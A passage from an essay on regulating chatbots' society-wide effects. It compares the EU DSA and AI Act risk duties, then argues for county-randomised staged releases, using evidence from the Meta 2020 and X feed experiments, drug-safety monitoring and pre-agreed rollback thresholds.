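| Society-wide effects that companies must assess | Civic discourse, elections, media pluralism, public health and others | Harmful manipulation, besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Left to the company | How to measure each risk and how much is acceptable | Whether any other risk is systemic |
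| Assessment before release | For features likely to have a critical impact | For each new model covered |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

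The DSA has the better list of harms, and the AI Act has the better timing. Applying both to a product such as ChatGPT could combine these strengths, but it could also leave a gap. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, a model built into a service of the size the DSA covers is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. That avoids duplicate paperwork, but OpenAI might leave the chat function out of its DSA assessment because it isn't search, and leave civic discourse out of its AI Act assessment because it isn't on the compulsory list. British Columbia's two drilling offices made much the same mistake when each relied on the other.

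### Political choices and technical language

In *Governing Platforms through Corporate Risk Management* (2025), the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that the language of systemic risk turns political choices into technical ones. Treating something as a risk to manage assumes that people agree on which outcome is bad and only need experts to estimate the risk. That assumption holds for a bridge collapse, but people disagree about what good public debate looks like, and some think a feed full of angry politics is a sign of democratic health. When a company rates the risk to civic discourse as medium, it takes a side in that disagreement, and the rating hides this. Griffin also expects companies to have the most influence over what the vague terms come to mean, since they write the assessments and have the staff and data to do it.

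The "bad actor" reports support this. Blaming foreign trolls costs a platform nothing, while blaming its own ranking system would threaten its income, and the reports mostly blame trolls. The Code of Practice is another example. Its drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional examples in March 2025. Whatever their reasons, measuring the danger could not have settled whether discrimination belongs on the same list as nerve gas.

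Companies also object to the vagueness. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that a regulated business should know with reasonable certainty how to comply. It notes that the DSA mentions addictive design only in its recitals, which have no formal legal force, yet the Commission has brought cases over it. In the same case, a company could first define the terms to suit itself, as Griffin fears, and the Commission could later impose its own definition, as the companies' lawyers fear.

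The argument for flexible duties is that legislators can't list harms they haven't seen. The EU adopted the DSA about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Vermeulen and Lemoine take the designation as evidence that the law can cover services that didn't exist when it was drafted. A fixed list from 2022 would probably also have left out runs of diet videos that are each legal. The Board similarly says that the framework lets regulators identify features that harm children as technology changes.

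Precise rules about civic discourse would also carry a danger, because if the law defined healthy debate, officials would have to decide which lawful opinions people were hearing too much of. It is arguably safer to let companies make the first judgement, in public and subject to challenge. Griffin's objections to the secrecy and missing evidence are stronger than the objection to the duty's breadth, and both of those problems can be fixed without defining good debate.

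The law could fix the method of measurement and leave the list of harms open. Liberties and its partner want the Commission to set core indicators or minimum requirements for evidence. A rule could require every company to publish a baseline, a measure of exposure and an estimate of what would have happened without each countermeasure. For ChatGPT, it could require a measure of how similar its answers are when different people ask the same political question. OpenAI could calculate this before a release. A country's parliament should decide how much similarity to accept, and the figure would inform its debate.

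## Staged release and monitoring as part of the test

Before a release, a developer can measure how similar its model's answers are to one another, but their effect on a country's debate depends on how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that testing a model alone can't settle most questions of this kind, because whether an output is safe depends on context that the model doesn't have. One of their examples is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks an employee to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email and the danger is in the attachment, so the only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails.

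Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think it makes sense to test models for wrong answers about elections. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider tests of models useless.

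The planning board's letters are a harder case than the email. Someone could in principle show the model the email's attachment, but a letter is harmful because of the other 39,999 letters, most of which don't exist when the model writes the first one. The developer could see the problem later, because its logs would contain thousands of requests about one wind farm. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that, when looking for misuse, it is easier to judge an account by its hundreds of past queries than to judge each query as it arrives.

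But if people wait until a technology's harms are apparent, control will have become "costly and slow", as David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980. While the technology is new, they can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many researchers cite this dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work, which was largely about how to escape it. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, to keep other options open, and to avoid depending on a few very large units. Releasing a chatbot that gains 100 million users in two months does nearly the opposite. A staged release follows the advice better, because the developer can learn from the first users while it can still withhold the product from everyone else.

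### Running a release as an experiment

Some companies already release products in stages. TikTok launched TikTok Lite in only two EU countries, France and Spain, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted customers. Such stages limit the damage a product can do but are poor experiments, because France and Spain differ from other EU countries in many ways, and vetted customers differ from the public. If a developer instead chooses at random who gets the product first, those people will on average be like the people still waiting, except that they have the product.

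The simplest version gives the chatbot to a random half of individual users. This would fail for the letters, just as paying some people to give up chatbots would, because the board's staff treat all residents' letters alike. If staff used to read 80% of letters in full and now read only 30%, the experiment would find 30% for both users and non-users, so the chatbot would appear to have no effect.

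Statisticians call this interference, because the treatment of some people changes the outcomes of others. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the share of a resident's letters that staff read in full, where *a* is 1 if the resident uses the chatbot and *b* is 1 if the other residents do. The total effect is

*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)] + [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of using the chatbot oneself, 30 − 30, or zero. The second is the effect of living among people who use it, 30 − 80, or a loss of 50 points. Comparing individuals can detect only the first effect.

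Such comparisons can miss a large part of the effect in real experiments too. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a study of 61 million Facebook users that tested messages encouraging people to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote and led another 280,000 to vote through their close friends, who therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the effect. The researchers found this by also comparing the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't.

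Nobody has a map of the effects that pass through newspapers, forums and officials like the one Facebook has of friendships. To measure those effects, the developer has to randomise whole communities, giving chatbot access to everyone in some counties and to nobody in the others.

### What it costs to randomise communities

People in the same county tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 residents of one county provide less information than 10,000 people from all over the country. The required sample therefore has to be larger by a factor of

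1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people in each community and *ρ* is the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between communities. With communities of 10,000 people and a *ρ* of 0.01, the factor is about 101. The experiment on 20 slanted answers about a ballot measure, which needed 981,000 people per group, would now need some 99 million, or about 9,900 communities per group.

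Choosing bigger communities barely helps. However many people live in each one, the experiment needs at least about 9,800 communities per group (981,000 × 0.01), and the United States has only about 3,100 counties. If all of them took part, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 percentage points or more, two and a half times the effect in the example. Comparing each county with its own earlier results would lower that minimum somewhat by removing lasting differences between counties.

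Damage to an institution is much easier to detect. Suppose the share of letters that staff read in full has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between counties, and researchers want to detect a fall of 10 points. That is half a standard deviation, so they would need only 63 counties per group. A staged release across American counties could therefore show whether a chatbot was damaging planning boards, even though it could not detect a slight shift in voters' opinions.

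In a stepped rollout, every region eventually gets the product, but in random order. A developer might divide 120 counties into four batches and release the chatbot to a new batch every three months, comparing counties that have it with counties still waiting. Suppose the share of letters read in full falls from 80% to 60% in the first batch and from 80% to 74% in the waiting counties, perhaps because residents there are using older chatbots more. The new chatbot then accounts for 14 percentage points of the first batch's decline, rather than the full 20 points found by comparing that batch before and after release.

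This design works for effects that appear within months. The last batch of counties gets the chatbot after nine months, which leaves no county for comparison, so the experiment would miss most of a loss of trust that takes five years. The experiment also can't measure pollution of the web, because people in the waiting counties read pages that people in the first counties publish. To measure that, the developer would have to randomise by language or country, and there are too few of either.

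### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

No developer appears to have published a chatbot release randomised in this way. The closest evidence comes from social media, where researchers have changed what individual users see. The largest project was a partnership between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election, and all its participants had agreed to take part.

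Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed people the newest posts first instead of using the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people fewer posts from sources on their own political side (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) showed people fewer posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation (*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate their accounts (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from people's feeds (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

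| Change | Participants and length | Effect on exposure or behaviour | Effect on political attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first | Consenting users of both platforms, three months | Much less time on the platforms; over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook | No significant change in polarization |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users, three months | Share of such posts fell from 54% to 36% | No measurable change on eight measures |
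| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | Users of both platforms, several months | Exposure fell by about 70% | No measurable change |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users, six weeks | Less political participation, mainly online | Effects on polarization close to zero |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users, six weeks | No detectable change in turnout or donations | No detectable change |

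These are good experiments, and they are evidence against the idea that a person's feed during an election campaign strongly shapes their politics. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The smallest effect on dislike of the other party that they could reliably detect was 0.019, which is still almost five times the effect of the 20 slanted answers.

These experiments provide much less evidence about effects on society. About half the participants in the like-minded experiment had an altered feed, or roughly one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, so candidates, newspapers and the participants' friends had no reason to behave differently. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with the newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. In their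 deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing many users, or the whole platform, could change how people get information and what news organisations cover. Their experiment could not measure these changes. The like-minded experiment also could not measure how years of earlier use had affected the participants.

The need for consent also shaped the sample. For the deactivation study, Facebook invited 10.6 million people. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 52,821 agreed to take part and to deactivate their accounts, and 19,857 made up the main sample. At that rate, a county of 10,000 people would supply about 19 participants, far too few to change the county.

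### A control group that changed during the experiment

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out a further problem with the newest-first feed experiment. While it was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The ordinary feed was the control condition, so the researchers were comparing the newest-first feed with one that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during this period.

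Guess and colleagues reported that the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the other feed, the gap without them would have been only about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the periods don't match exactly, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

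The criticism mainly concerns whether Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's attitudes, but the finding of no effect on attitudes now applies to a comparison with an unusual version of Facebook. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its product. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could deliberately improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it. A chatbot developer could spoil a staged release in the same way, even by accident, if it updated the old model in the waiting counties.

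### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers ran two later experiments without the platform's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the fact that X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

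| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in percentage points | Effect of switching off, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0, not significant |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8, not significant |
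| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2, not significant |

The last row suggests why the effects were lopsided. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

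Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. Only about 1,200 participants had used that feed before the experiment, and they had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

If this asymmetry is real, the 2020 experiments are less reassuring. They mostly took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years, and finding that removal had no effect doesn't show that exposure had none. Nyhan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. For ethical reasons, they had reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it. The best scientific argument for a staged release is probably that researchers can study the effect of starting to use a new chatbot only around the time of its release, because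 soon afterwards hardly anyone is new to it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered posts on X as the page loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those that expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people used the extension for ten days, with their feeds unchanged for the first three. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same throughout, those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

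The two effects were about equally large, even though the extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% in one group and raised it by only 23% in the other. Adding hostile posts may have a stronger effect than removing them, which would fit the other experiment on X. But the margins of error for both effects run from about 0.2 to more than 4 degrees, so the true effects may also differ greatly in size.

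Both experiments randomised individuals, so they have the same limitation as the Facebook experiments. If X's algorithm also changes what journalists cover or how politicians talk, that change reaches people on both feeds, and comparing the two groups can't detect it.

### Learning from drug safety

Monitoring doesn't require randomisation, and medicine has done it for decades. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how drugs go through staged tests before approval. Health providers, patients and manufacturers then report suspected side effects to public databases. Reports to a US vaccine database helped researchers discover that Covid vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Monitoring can also improve later tests.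 After a database of medical device failures showed that some were related to race, US health officials issued guidelines on who should take part in trials.

This system works best for rare and distinctive harms. Suppose myocarditis normally affects ten in a million young men each month. If a million young men get a vaccine and doctors report 60 cases within a month, the excess is obvious. But suppose a chatbot raises the share of adults who distrust the news from 40% to 40.2%. Among a million adults, that adds 2,000 people to the 400,000 who already distrusted the news, and none of them would think to report their distrust as a side effect.

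Institutions would make better reporters than individuals. A planning officer notices when letters start to sound the same, and a forum's moderators notice when they can't keep up. A public database of such reports could show that the same change was happening in 50 counties at once, though it wouldn't prove the cause.

### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

Monitoring is of little use unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a problem. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose treating an audit as a continuous statistical check on whether a released system stays within set limits. They illustrate the difficulty with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly predicted reoffending at different rates for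 different races. The developer replied that it was fair by another definition, under which a given score means the same for every group. ProPublica and the developer used the same data but disagreed about the standard. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to settle such questions by working out with the people affected what the goals are and what would happen otherwise, before studying the system in ordinary use.

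A plan for the planning boards could have four parts:

| Part | What it could contain |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline recorded before launch | Letters per proposal, their similarity, and the share that staff read in full, from two years of files in 126 counties |
| Usage data shared with outsiders | Weekly number of letters to officials that the chatbot drafts in each county, without names or text |
| Fixed indicators | Share of letters read in full; share of residents who get a reply |
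| Condition for rollback | If either share falls 10 points more than in the waiting counties, the developer stops the rollout and switches off letter drafting where it has begun |

The last part has a precedent. Nyhan and colleagues adopted a stopping rule inspired by clinical trials. They would have ended the experiment before the election if certain measures of participants' welfare had changed much more than expected.

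Repeated checks also need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. If researchers check one indicator every month and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the checks are independent. Lowering the monthly risk to 0.4% brings the yearly risk down to about 5%. Fewer good products are then stopped by mistake, but harm takes longer to confirm, so bad products may run for a few more months. It is better to choose the threshold before the developer has paying customers to lose.

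### What developers and governments do in 2026

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) found that monitoring after release was largely absent. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports and monitoring for some systems, but enforcement and coverage lag behind those in aviation and medicine. The voluntary AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone but cannot require them. All these channels are better suited to events with a date and a victim than to gradual changes, such as a shift in how officials treat their mail.

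Developers do study how people use their products. Weidinger and colleagues mention Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in large numbers of real conversations, as a promising source of more realistic tests before release. Developers could use such a tool to detect thousands of letters about one wind farm. Vadlamani and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST has included large-scale effects among six categories of monitoring after release. European law gives approved researchers a way to obtain data from the largest platforms. But none of these arrangements requires a public baseline before a launch or commits a developer to withdraw a model if an indicator of public trust gets worse.

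### Consent, rivals and the power to stop

A staged release by county would involve people who never agreed to it, including residents like the engineer who don't use the chatbot. But an ordinary release exposes everyone at once without asking them either, and releasing to counties in random order only delays exposure for some. The more serious ethical problem is that a developer would be looking for harm it already suspects. A county's elected officials could decide whether to join, as they do on other matters that affect all residents, though counties that volunteer may not be typical.

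Starting with a few counties limits the damage, but it also limits what researchers can learn. With ten counties per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 25 percentage points in the share of letters that staff read in full. Switching the chatbot off may not undo the damage. The people who followed activists on X kept following them, and staff who have learned to skim letters may go on skimming. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

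A rival's release could ruin the comparison. Suppose a rival releases a similar chatbot everywhere in the second month. Staff in the waiting counties soon read only 30% of letters in full too, so the difference between the groups disappears, although both rates have fallen by 50 percentage points. The first developer could truthfully report that its release made no difference. To prevent this, a regulator would have to make all the large developers release in the same order of counties. That would delay useful products and might protect established companies from new competitors. Vadlamani and colleagues describe strong pressure on companies to release quickly, which means few would volunteer to wait.

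Companies also control most of the evidence. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the 2020 project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Researchers can work without the company, as both teams did on X, but then they see less. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, only 599 of the 4,965 participants ran the extension that recorded their feeds at the end. Outsiders couldn't even see how many people in a county were asking a chatbot for letters.

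Finally, someone has to be able to act on the result. Nyhan and colleagues could enforce their stopping rule because it applied only to their own experiment, and health officials could change the vaccine advice because that was their job. If an experiment showed that planning boards in 63 counties had stopped reading letters properly, no American agency would have a clear duty to halt the rollout. The European Commission could open a case over a chatbot as large as ChatGPT, but its cases have taken years. A developer could promise in advance to abide by the result, but it would be under great pressure to break its promise if a rival was already selling the same thing.
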